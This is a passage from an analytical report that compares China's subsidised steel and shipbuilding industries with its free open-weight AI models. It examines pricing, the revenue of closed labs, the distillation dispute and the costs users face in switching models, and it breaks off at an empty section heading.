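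Local governments often help steel mills stay in business. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counted 59 provincial and municipal programmes supporting steel in China in 2025 (OECD, 2026). Yunhe County in Zhejiang offered grants of up to 2.3 percent of a company's annual sales, plus a bonus for each tonne above an agreed level. Banks in Hebei approved 27.2 billion yuan of cheap loans for cleaner steelmaking, with no binding requirement to close old capacity.

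Some of this support contradicts national policy. From 2021 Beijing generally required steelmakers to close more capacity than they built, but some of the plants they closed were barely running or had already stopped. The government suspended the scheme in 2024 and proposed stricter rules a year later. Several provinces openly promote steel exports, but much of the surplus comes from local officials protecting local companies.

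China used 831 million tonnes of steel in 2025, 6.9 percent less than the year before, mainly because of its property slump. Its mills cut production by only 4.3 percent, to 961 million tonnes. That left a surplus of about 130 million tonnes, and China exported a record 131 million, up from 52 million in 2020. Export earnings grew much more slowly than tonnage because prices fell.

In 2025, steelmakers worldwide could have produced 640 million tonnes more than customers used. China's share of this excess passed 50 percent late in the year, according to *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (Groeneweg, 2026). The OECD projects an excess of up to 745 million tonnes by 2028, but that assumes companies complete every planned project and close nothing, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

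The OECD also found that in 2024 the median Chinese steel company received about 15 times as much subsidy, relative to its assets, as the median company elsewhere. These subsidies include grants, tax breaks and cheap loans. This ratio can be high just because other companies receive very little, so it doesn't measure how much subsidies lowered Chinese prices. A more useful finding is that heavily subsidised steelmakers gained market share even when they were less profitable and more indebted than their competitors.

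### Closures, tariffs and the companies that use steel

Between 2021 and 2025, steelmaking capacity fell by 40 percent in Britain and 7 percent in Japan. ArcelorMittal closed its South African mills for long products such as bars. Cheap imports, expensive energy and weak demand all contributed. Across all OECD countries, capacity fell by just 0.4 percent, so the industry outside China has shrunk much less overall than in the worst-hit countries.

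By the end of 2025, governments had 395 anti-dumping and anti-subsidy measures on steel in place or under investigation, 113 of them aimed at China. These duties apply to particular products from particular countries, which makes them fairly easy to avoid. After OECD countries acted against Chinese steel in 2023 and 2024, the OECD found 88 cases in which China exported more of the same product to Southeast Asia. In 51 of those cases, Southeast Asian countries then exported more of it to OECD markets. This suggests that Chinese steel was rerouted but does not prove it, since Southeast Asia also makes its own steel.

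Governments have therefore turned to much broader barriers. The United States raised its tariff on most steel to 50 percent in June 2025. In April 2026 the European Union agreed to cut its steel import quotas by about 47 percent and charge a 50 percent tariff on imports above them.

Companies that buy steel pay for much of this protection. In January 2026, hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel, cost about 50 percent more in the European Union than in China, and more than twice as much in the United States as in China. Tariffs explain only part of these gaps, but American manufacturers still compete with foreign ones that pay less for steel.

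Protection also tends to spread from steel to products made from it. The OECD's case studies found that when countries restrict steel imports, trade in steel products such as tools and fasteners usually grows. Foreign makers can undercut domestic ones that pay more for their steel, so governments extend tariffs to these products. The United States now charges a 25 percent tariff on many goods made substantially of steel. The AI equivalent of a steel user is a company such as Anysphere, which built its coding model on Moonshot's weights and would face higher costs if it had to replace them.

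### What China gained from subsidising shipyards

China made shipbuilding a priority in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, but it published no full account of what it spent. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred the amount from how shipyards behaved. They used records of 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014 to estimate each yard's building costs and, for Chinese yards, the cost of entering the industry or expanding. If Chinese yards began to act as though their costs had suddenly dropped, and factors such as steel prices could not explain it, they treated the drop as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry up to 2050 with and without the subsidies.

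They estimate that the subsidies were worth 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013. About 431 billion yuan of this helped new yards enter the industry, for example through cheap coastal land. They also count simpler licensing as a subsidy, although it costs the government little. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi found subsidies of only $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion between 2006 and 2012, according to Microeconomic Insights' *China's hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*. That study covered production subsidies for one class of cargo ship, so both estimates can be right, but the total depends on what researchers count.

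The subsidies raised China's share of the world market by 42 percent in relative terms. In the simulations, South Korea's share falls from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20 percent, which implies that China's rises from about 29 to 41 percent. China had won only 14 percent of orders in 2003, according to VoxChina's *Industrial Policy*, so its share would probably have grown a great deal without the subsidies. About 70 percent of the extra Chinese output came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards.

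China's shipbuilders earned little from this expansion. The simulations give the following returns over the life of the industry:

| Policy | Extra profit for Chinese shipbuilders per yuan of subsidy |
| --- | --- |
| All subsidies together | 0.18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 0.32 |
| Production subsidies only | 0.50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 0.74 |
| Production and investment subsidies, 2006–08 boom only | 0.38 |
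| Production and investment subsidies, 2009–13 slump only | 0.70 |

Entry subsidies were the least effective because they attracted small, inefficient yards. From 2006 to 2013, 143 yards entered the industry, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies, and many stood idle after the financial crisis. China also spent 90 percent of the money during the boom, when subsidies were less effective because yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. Shipowners worldwide gained about 290 billion yuan from lower prices, but few of them were Chinese, so including the gain to Chinese shipowners raises the overall return only from 0.18 to 0.24.

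Barwick and colleagues looked for other reasons to subsidise shipbuilding. The industry had too many competitors for China to capture the large profits described in Brander and Spencer's theory, and yards' costs did not fall as they built more ships. But the larger world fleet reduced freight rates by about 6 percent and increased China's trade by roughly $144 billion a year, though the benefit to China would be much smaller than the value of that trade. Yards that also built warships may have benefited. A government that cared mainly about trade or its navy might therefore accept a poor financial return, and Beijing might do the same with AI.

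### When many governments subsidise at once

Rotunno and colleagues, whose IMF paper found that China's subsidies raise its exports in advanced industries by about 12 percent, also estimated the size of subsidies in China, the United States and the European Union. They counted subsidy announcements and used the budgets of measures from 2023 and 2024 to estimate the value of earlier ones. By this estimate, grants and similar direct support averaged 1.8 percent of value added in China's goods industries between 2015 and 2023, compared with 1.3 percent in the United States and 0.6 percent in the European Union. These gaps are far smaller than the one in steel, although the estimate leaves out tax breaks and cheap loans.

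In the paper's model, an industry becomes more productive as it grows. A subsidy to Chinese electronics therefore lowers prices directly, then lowers costs further by drawing in more workers. With every country's subsidies in place, China's share of world electronics exports rises from 39 to 45 percent. Electronics employment falls by 6 percent in the United States and 2 percent in the European Union, which makes those industries less productive. China also loses some textile and farm exports as workers move into electronics.

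Real wages rise in most countries, and most of all in China, but real income falls in most of them after taxpayers pay for the subsidies. Adding American and Chinese tariffs up to March 2026 leaves world income 0.3 percent lower than it would be without the subsidies or tariffs. The United States gains slightly, mainly because only China retaliates in the model.

The size of these effects is uncertain because it depends on how much growth raises an industry's productivity. China's exports in advanced industries rise by only 5 percent if growth does not raise productivity, and by more than 40 percent under a higher published estimate of the effect. The economic model combines all services into one industry with no subsidies and no productivity gains from growth, so its results apply to chips and servers but not to paid access to AI models.

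### How far AI resembles steel and solar panels

The table separates weights from inference because they have very different costs.

| | Steel | Solar panels | Model weights | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of one more unit | Ore, coal or scrap, energy and labour | Silicon, other materials, energy and labour | Almost nothing per copy | Chip time and electricity for every request |
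| Can rivals copy the product? | Yes, but they need a mill | Yes, but they need factories and wafers | Yes, by downloading the file if the licence allows it | Yes, for open models, if they have enough suitable chips |
| Learning from production | Probably little, as the technology is mature | Considerable | None from making copies; some from training each model | Some, as hosts learn to serve more requests per chip |
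| How fast it becomes obsolete | Slowly; furnaces last for decades | Panels last 25 years or more; factories date much sooner | Often within months | Chips lose much of their value within a few years |
| Can capacity stand idle? | Yes, but blast furnaces are hard to stop and restart | Yes, though loans still have to be repaid | There is no copying capacity to idle | Yes, and the chips can switch to other models or to training |
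| Can a supplier cut it off? | New deliveries only, and many countries make steel | New panels only; installed ones keep working | Future models only; downloaded copies keep working | Yes, immediately, though other hosts can still run open models |

Surplus output does not explain why developers release weights. A steelmaker exports because it has steel it cannot sell at home, whereas a developer never has unsold copies of a model. Weak demand in China could still push developers to seek foreign customers, but they would be selling inference rather than weights.

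A data centre behaves much more like a steel mill. If a host spent $0.30 on electricity to process a million tokens and another $1 on chips it had already bought, it would rather sell those tokens for $0.50 than leave the chips idle. If China had far more suitable chips than its own customers needed, hosts could sell access abroad below full cost for years, and local governments might cut the hosts' power bills to keep them open.

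Half-empty data centres in inland China show that overbuilding is possible. But in 2026 the best Chinese labs were short of good chips, and Moonshot was turning customers away, so a surplus like the one in steel doesn't explain the labs' low prices. A future glut might clear faster than one in steel, because chips become obsolete sooner than furnaces and can do other work in the meantime.

The lesson about entry applies to AI more directly. China has hundreds of registered language models, and each developer that trains its own from scratch pays to repeat work that others are already doing. Vouchers that help new developers start training resemble the entry subsidies that brought China a poor return in shipbuilding. However, other developers can still use a failed lab's open weights, whereas a failed shipyard leaves much less that competitors can use.

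Steel also suggests that a tariff or ban on Chinese models would be easy to avoid. Chinese steel can enter another market after processing in Southeast Asia. Similarly, a company can retrain Chinese weights and sell the result under its own name, and it doesn't need to build a factory to do so. Canada already applies a surtax to imports containing steel melted in China, wherever the final product comes from. A similar rule for AI would require knowing which model a product was built on, and a customer who sees only the product's answers may have no reliable way to check.

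## How free models affect the prices, revenue and investment of closed labs

Free Chinese models have taken a large share of developers' AI use from the leading American closed labs and have put downward pressure on prices. But the labs' revenue was still growing fast in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each had nearly 50 percent more revenue in the third quarter than in the second. Smaller developers, whose models are neither the cheapest nor the best, have probably suffered more.

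### How a free model threatens a closed lab's income

Let c be the cost of inference per million tokens, F the amount a lab spent on research and training for a model, and N the number of tokens, in millions, that it sells before customers move to a newer model. To break even, the lab must charge an average of c + F/N per million tokens.

Hosts of a free model don't pay F, so competition among them pushes its price towards c. In July 2026, for example, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest independent host charged $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

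If customers value the closed model at v more per million tokens than the free one, the closed lab can charge up to about c + v, where c is the cost of inference per million tokens. It recovers its training cost, F, only if v is at least F/N, where N is the number of tokens it sells, in millions. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion on training a model, inference costs $2 per million tokens, and it sells 2,000 trillion tokens. F/N is then $2, so the lab must charge $4 per million tokens to break even. If it loses half its sales to a cheaper alternative, F/N doubles to $4 and the lab must charge $6.

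Most customers will split their work between models. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that an average task in its tests cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model. A company with 1,000 such tasks a day would pay $2,750 to run them all on Fable. If it moved 950 of them to DeepSeek, it would pay $137.50 for Fable and $38 for DeepSeek.

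Anthropic would still receive 78 percent of the company's AI spending, but its income from the company would have fallen by 95 percent. A closed lab can therefore keep most of the spending in a market and still lose most of its income. For Anthropic's income to return to its old level, the company would need 20 times as much work that only Fable could do.

### What open and closed models charge for similar work

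Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another to finish a task. The table therefore shows both prices per token and the cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. The January prices come from Luong, the July costs from The Economist, and the October prices are those at the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Prices per million tokens assume three input tokens for every output token.

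| Date and measure | Chinese model | American closed model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January, per million tokens | Kimi K2.5, $1.20 | GPT-5.2, $4.81 | 4.0 |
| July, per task | Kimi K3, $0.95 | Claude Fable, $2.75 | 2.9 |
| July, per task | DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.04 | Claude Fable, $2.75 | 69 |
| October, per million tokens | Kimi K3.1 Pro, $4.00 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $4.00 | 1.0 |
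| October, per million tokens | Kimi K3.1 Pro, $4.00 | Claude Opus 5.5, $8.00 | 2.0 |

In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's capability index at a quarter of the price. Moonshot's October price was much closer to American prices, but the company set it 12 days before publishing the weights, when no other host could undercut it. The very low prices are mainly for models such as DeepSeek's, which customers use for simpler work.

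At October's prices, a customer would save nothing by using Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Opus 5.5 if Kimi needed twice as many tokens. Kimi would cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol if it needed even slightly more tokens than Sol.

Caching makes prices even harder to compare. AI agents send the same instructions and files to a model many times, and hosts charge much less for text they have kept in a cache. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of labs, new input costs nearly 8 times as much per token as cached input, and output costs 28 times as much as cached input, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). At those prices, if 99 percent of an agent's tokens are input, caching 90 percent of that input cuts the bill by about three-quarters, so a good cache can save the agent's user more than a lower list price would.

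The gap is larger across a wider range of models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open one. The analysis describes the gap as unchanged since 2023, but its margin of error covers anything from the gap narrowing by 23 percent a year to widening by 86 percent a year. The analysis also doesn't adjust for quality, and many of the most capable models are closed.

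### Most of the tokens, but a quarter of the money

Open-weight models processed 78 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. These figures imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models.

Spending on closed models also grew. Total spending on OpenRouter in late November was 8.4 times its level in early January. Even if closed models had received all of the January spending, their revenue would have grown about sixfold by November. They might have earned more without free alternatives, but many of the new uses might never have started at the higher price.

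Over the same period, the average price per token fell by 84 percent. This overstates the price cuts, because customers also moved to cheaper models and agents sent far more cached text. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026.

The contrast is sharper when models are grouped by country. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones. One of the American models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is open-weight. The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, which are not broken down by country. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending on writing software, the platform's largest spending category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, as 陈 (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle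 bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. The figures therefore understate the use of both closed models, by omitting ChatGPT subscriptions, and open models, by omitting companies that run Qwen privately. The host Fireworks alone was processing about 280 trillion tokens a week in August, more than OpenRouter's weekly total in late November.

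The shift was similar but smaller on a second marketplace, a gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56 percent of tokens in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Developers who use these services can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most companies do.

Evidence about large companies is thinner. The Next Web's *The 'death zone'* (2026) puts the share of American AI start-ups using Chinese open models at roughly 80 percent but gives no source. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is firmer evidence about its own customers. At the end of September, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn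 of short-term compute*), meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even if many of them had also begun using open models.

Companies had reason to try open models to protect their access to AI as well as to save money. In 2026 the US government made Fable unavailable worldwide for three weeks, which The Economist says led many companies to reconsider their dependence on a single lab. The government's decision therefore caused some of the shift to Chinese models.

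### Whether the closed labs' accounts show injury

The table draws on *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
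| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The adjusted results leave out employees' share awards and, for Anthropic, charitable donations. With these included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

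OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, so its prices were well below full cost (c + F/N in the formula above). Chinese developers are therefore not the only ones selling below full cost. OpenAI's margin was still improving, which would be unlikely if free models were ruining it.

In its filing, Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and $2 billion of donations. Computing bought this way costs much more than computing reserved years ahead, and Deutscher writes that Anthropic needed it because demand was higher than it had expected. This implies that Anthropic had a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of customers.

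The evidence of harm is strongest for prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). If customers had bought the same amount without the price cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47.

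Chinese competition probably explains some of that $600 million, but OpenAI was also cutting prices. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the prices of its newest models to attract business customers, and that its business revenue doubled in the third quarter. Many of those customers could have gone to Anthropic. Competition this strong between two closed labs would lower their prices somewhat even without a free alternative.

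Anthropic's growth did slow sharply from 144 percent in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers objected to how long Anthropic retained data from Fable. Demand may also have dipped over the summer. None of these explanations involves China, though a disappointing closed model gives customers more reason to try an open one.

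By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Burns had argued that free models would drive investors away from American labs, but this had not happened by then.

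### The autumn fall in AI shares

The sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that open models hurt closed labs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in October. Most listed companies that investors treat as AI stocks sell chips, cloud computing or data centres, which they can also sell to companies that host open models. A switch from Claude to Kimi hurts these suppliers only if it reduces total spending on computing.

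Investors had other reasons to worry. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes this as $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. The labs had also promised to buy enormous amounts of computing, and their suppliers' future income depended on whether the labs could pay.

Free models may have added to these doubts by limiting how much the labs could charge. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) found that token use on OpenRouter rose 39 percent in the latest four-week comparison while spending stayed flat. Its measure of how strongly use responds to price fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1, a small price cut increases use just enough to keep spending the same. If the wider market behaved like OpenRouter,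 further price cuts by either DeepSeek or OpenAI would have added little revenue, which would worry investors.

Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025 as investors reacted to a single Chinese release. The autumn decline took weeks and followed many kinds of news, so its timing cannot show how much open models contributed.

### The squeeze on smaller labs and Western open-weight developers

Small closed labs are more exposed because they spread their training costs over fewer sales. Suppose a large lab and a small one each spend $500 million on a model. The large lab has to recover $0.50 per million tokens if it sells 1,000 trillion tokens, while the small lab has to recover $10 per million if it sells 50 trillion. The small lab also has a lower v, because its model is usually further from the frontier.

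According to The Next Web, Bloomberg uses the term "death zone" for the part of the market where American companies cannot match free Chinese models on price and do not have models good enough to charge more for. These companies can specialise, try to reach the frontier, or stop selling models and build products on open ones. Cheap Chinese weights help companies that choose the last option.

Western developers of open-weight models can lose users and reputation to a Chinese release, even though it cannot undercut them on price. Meta lost its place as the default choice to Qwen, but it earns its money from advertising. Mistral, a French developer that has released many of its models' weights, depends much more on hosting models and adapting them for companies. Any host can offer the same services with a free Chinese model, so Mistral probably has more to lose than Meta.

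New American developers are still entering the market for open models despite Chinese competition. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched an open-weight model in July 2026. Nvidia has been expanding its Nemotron family, which helps it sell chips, and Amazon released Ergo in December. The competition does seem to favour companies that also sell complementary products, such as chips.

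The clearest winners among companies are hosts. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 78 to 131 in a year.

### The distillation dispute

American labs and officials say that some Chinese developers avoided some research costs by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, senior US officials accused it of distilling leading American models and threatened an investigation and sanctions.

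China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them, and that some already had world-leading abilities. It also said many American companies distil Chinese models, and nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese ones.

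The ministry's first argument somewhat weakens the claim that Moonshot copied the very latest American model. But a developer could have learned from earlier models, so a short gap does not rule out distillation. The point about American companies does not rebut the accusation, because permissive Chinese licences allow others to train on a model's outputs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

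The most useful evidence would be the labs' account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. A Chinese model's resemblance to Claude in style or mistakes is weaker evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote. A lag of a few months is consistent with both copying and independent research by a lab with fewer chips. Large-scale distillation is plausible given the public evidence, but that evidence does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

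That share matters because copying lowers the return on frontier research. A developer that distils has a smaller F and can catch up sooner. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on a model, sells 10 trillion tokens a day, and can charge $5 more per million than the best free model until that model catches up. Its lead earns it $50 million a day, so it needs 100 days to recover its spending. A six-month lead brings in about $9 billion. A lead of 93 days, the gap that Raschka measured in December, brings in $4.65 billion, which is $350 million less than the lab spent.

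### Research incentives and the gains to users

That example assumes that the premium disappears as soon as a free model reaches the same score, but customers don't behave that way. Closed models kept most of the spending on OpenRouter even though their lead was only about three months. Some customers pay for reliability or support, and for others a slightly better model saves more in employees' time than it costs in tokens. Axios quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, comparing frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", but a company with a hard programming problem may still want a frontier model.

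Competition can increase research as well as reduce it. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation among British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as an inverted U. Companies with close rivals had a strong reason to get ahead, but those far behind could become discouraged. OpenAI and Anthropic currently resemble the companies with close rivals, since each must keep improving to stay ahead of the other and of the free models. A smaller lab in Bloomberg's "death zone" looks more like the companies that were far behind.

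Chinese research also lowers American labs' costs. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising the large-scale use of the mixture-of-experts design in open models near the frontier. In this design, which DeepSeek did not invent, a model uses only its most relevant parts for each request. Chinese labs published many details of their methods, so competitors could adopt their improvements without repeating all the experiments. Any estimate of what American labs lose from distillation should therefore also count what they learn from open releases.

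Most of the revenue a closed lab loses when prices fall goes to its customers as savings. In the example of 1,000 tasks a day, Anthropic loses $2,612.50 in revenue, of which the customer saves $2,574.50 and whoever runs DeepSeek receives $38. This transfer makes the world poorer only if it leads labs to give up research that would have been worth more than it cost. That risk is greatest if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, because slower progress at the frontier would then also slow the development of free models.

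The labs' investment showed no sign of such a slowdown by November 2026. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. Its commitments to buy or lease computing and other infrastructure had reached $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

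The second figure averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Even a profitable lab with these commitments needs its sales to keep growing quickly. If free models took over enough work to stop that growth, Anthropic would still owe the money, and investors would have good reason not to fund the next round of research.

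## Whether users of free models become dependent on them

Chinese models are now the most common starting point for people who build on open weights, but there is little sign so far that many users depend on them. A user depends on a supplier only if leaving would be expensive and the supplier could harm the user by raising prices or stopping supply. The customers whose choices researchers can observe often change models within weeks. Companies and governments that have retrained Chinese weights, or bought Chinese hardware to run them, are more likely to be dependent, but they are much harder to study.

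### What downloads and derivatives measure

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each time it runs can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy may add only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights receive about three-quarters of all downloads, and Qwen's lead comes mainly from these. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads.

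The result also depends on which models researchers count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole site rather than the main language models, and it found a much smaller lead for China, which had 17.1 percent of downloads over the latest year compared with 15.8 percent for the United States.

Derivative models are better evidence of commitment, because somebody has put work into each one. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts more than 113,000 built on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Many of these are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses.

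Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. But earlier leaders lost their leads quickly. France's Mistral had 57 percent in December 2023, and by February 2026 all European developers together had 4 percent. Meta reached 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. These figures cover only new projects, so they don't show whether older projects also switched models. They suggest that leading one year does little to protect a developer's share of new projects the next year.

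Users will also download a good American model when one is available. Six months after its release, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times the downloads in Lambert and Brand's benchmark for popular models of its size and age.

### Which models scientists choose

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured use more directly by searching 21 million scientific papers for the names of AI models. Software trained on labelled passages then picked out the papers that used a model in their research. It excluded papers that only mentioned a model, and was also meant to exclude those that used one only for help with writing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

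About 40 percent of these papers used only one family of models. They are the most informative because their authors had to choose, whereas papers that compare many models often include Qwen for completeness. In the first half of 2026, 44 percent of the single-family papers used an open-weight family: 22 percent used Qwen, 8.6 percent Llama and 3 percent DeepSeek, with other families making up the rest. The share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 44 percent.

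Scientists in China account for much of the shift. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent, up from close to zero in 2023. Chinese models are therefore spreading abroad, but most foreign scientists still use other models. This comparison is less certain than the overall shares because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen.

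### Companies and governments that build on Chinese models

Cursor's Composer 2 and Airbnb's customer-support system both use Chinese weights. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, built its first in-house model, Tenet, on Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot (Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*).

It is unclear how common this is. The often-repeated figure that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese models seems to come from an estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Catherine Thorbecke reports a narrower claim in the Taipei Times, that about 80 percent of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI choose Chinese models. That figure excludes start-ups that use only closed models.

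Large companies seem more cautious. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said in August 2026 that clients were asking about open-weight models, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point" (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American researchers, including those at companies, often refer to Chinese models in their papers, but American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but don't want to say so in a legal document. Another reason may be that the patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, so many inventions from 2025 and 2026 are not yet public.

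American products lead by a wide margin among the general public. ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, nearly 13 times as many as DeepSeek's, according to figures in Luong's paper.

Some governments also build on Chinese weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It has released versions built on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so it could drop any one of these without starting again. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes mixing American and Chinese models in this way as a deliberate hedge.

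Malaysia's plan involved a much closer tie to China. In 2025 its government launched what it called sovereign AI, using DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode shows Malaysia's dependence on the United States at least as much as its dependence on China.

### What it costs to replace a model

A company that sends ordinary requests to a hosted model can sometimes switch by changing one line of code. A company that has built a product around a model has more to do:

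- **Retraining.** The company can't transfer the changes it made to the old weights, because another model's weights have a different structure. It has to train the new model on the same examples, which it can keep.
- **Prompts and tools.** Models differ in how they follow instructions and call other software, so engineers have to rewrite both.
- **Testing.** The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well.
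- **Skills.** Staff know the old model's habits and the software that goes with it.
- **Hardware.** Engineers may have tuned the company's chips and serving software to run one family of models quickly.

Suppose a company has retrained Alibaba's Qwen model to answer customer-support messages. The company can switch to Alibaba's next model or to an American open-weight one. The costs below are invented for illustration.

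| Task | Alibaba's next model | American model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for retraining | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Adapting the training code | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and tools | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Testing | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Staff training | $0 | $8,000 |
| Tuning the hardware | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $76,000 | $132,000 |

Of the $132,000, $76,000 is the cost of changing to any new model. Only the other $56,000 is the added cost of leaving Alibaba. If the two models were equally good, Alibaba could charge up to $56,000 more than the American developer before the company had a reason to leave. The company could also keep its current model and pay neither developer.

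Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the company uses the model. If the American model cut its running costs by 20 percent, a company that spends $50,000 a month on inference would need just over 13 months to recover $132,000. By then a better model would probably be available. A company that spends $500,000 a month would need about six weeks. Small users are therefore more likely to become dependent on a model, although a supplier has less to gain from each of them.

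AI agents that write code should make the engineering work cheaper. The cost of testing will probably fall more slowly, because the company still has to decide which mistakes it can accept.

### How often users actually switch

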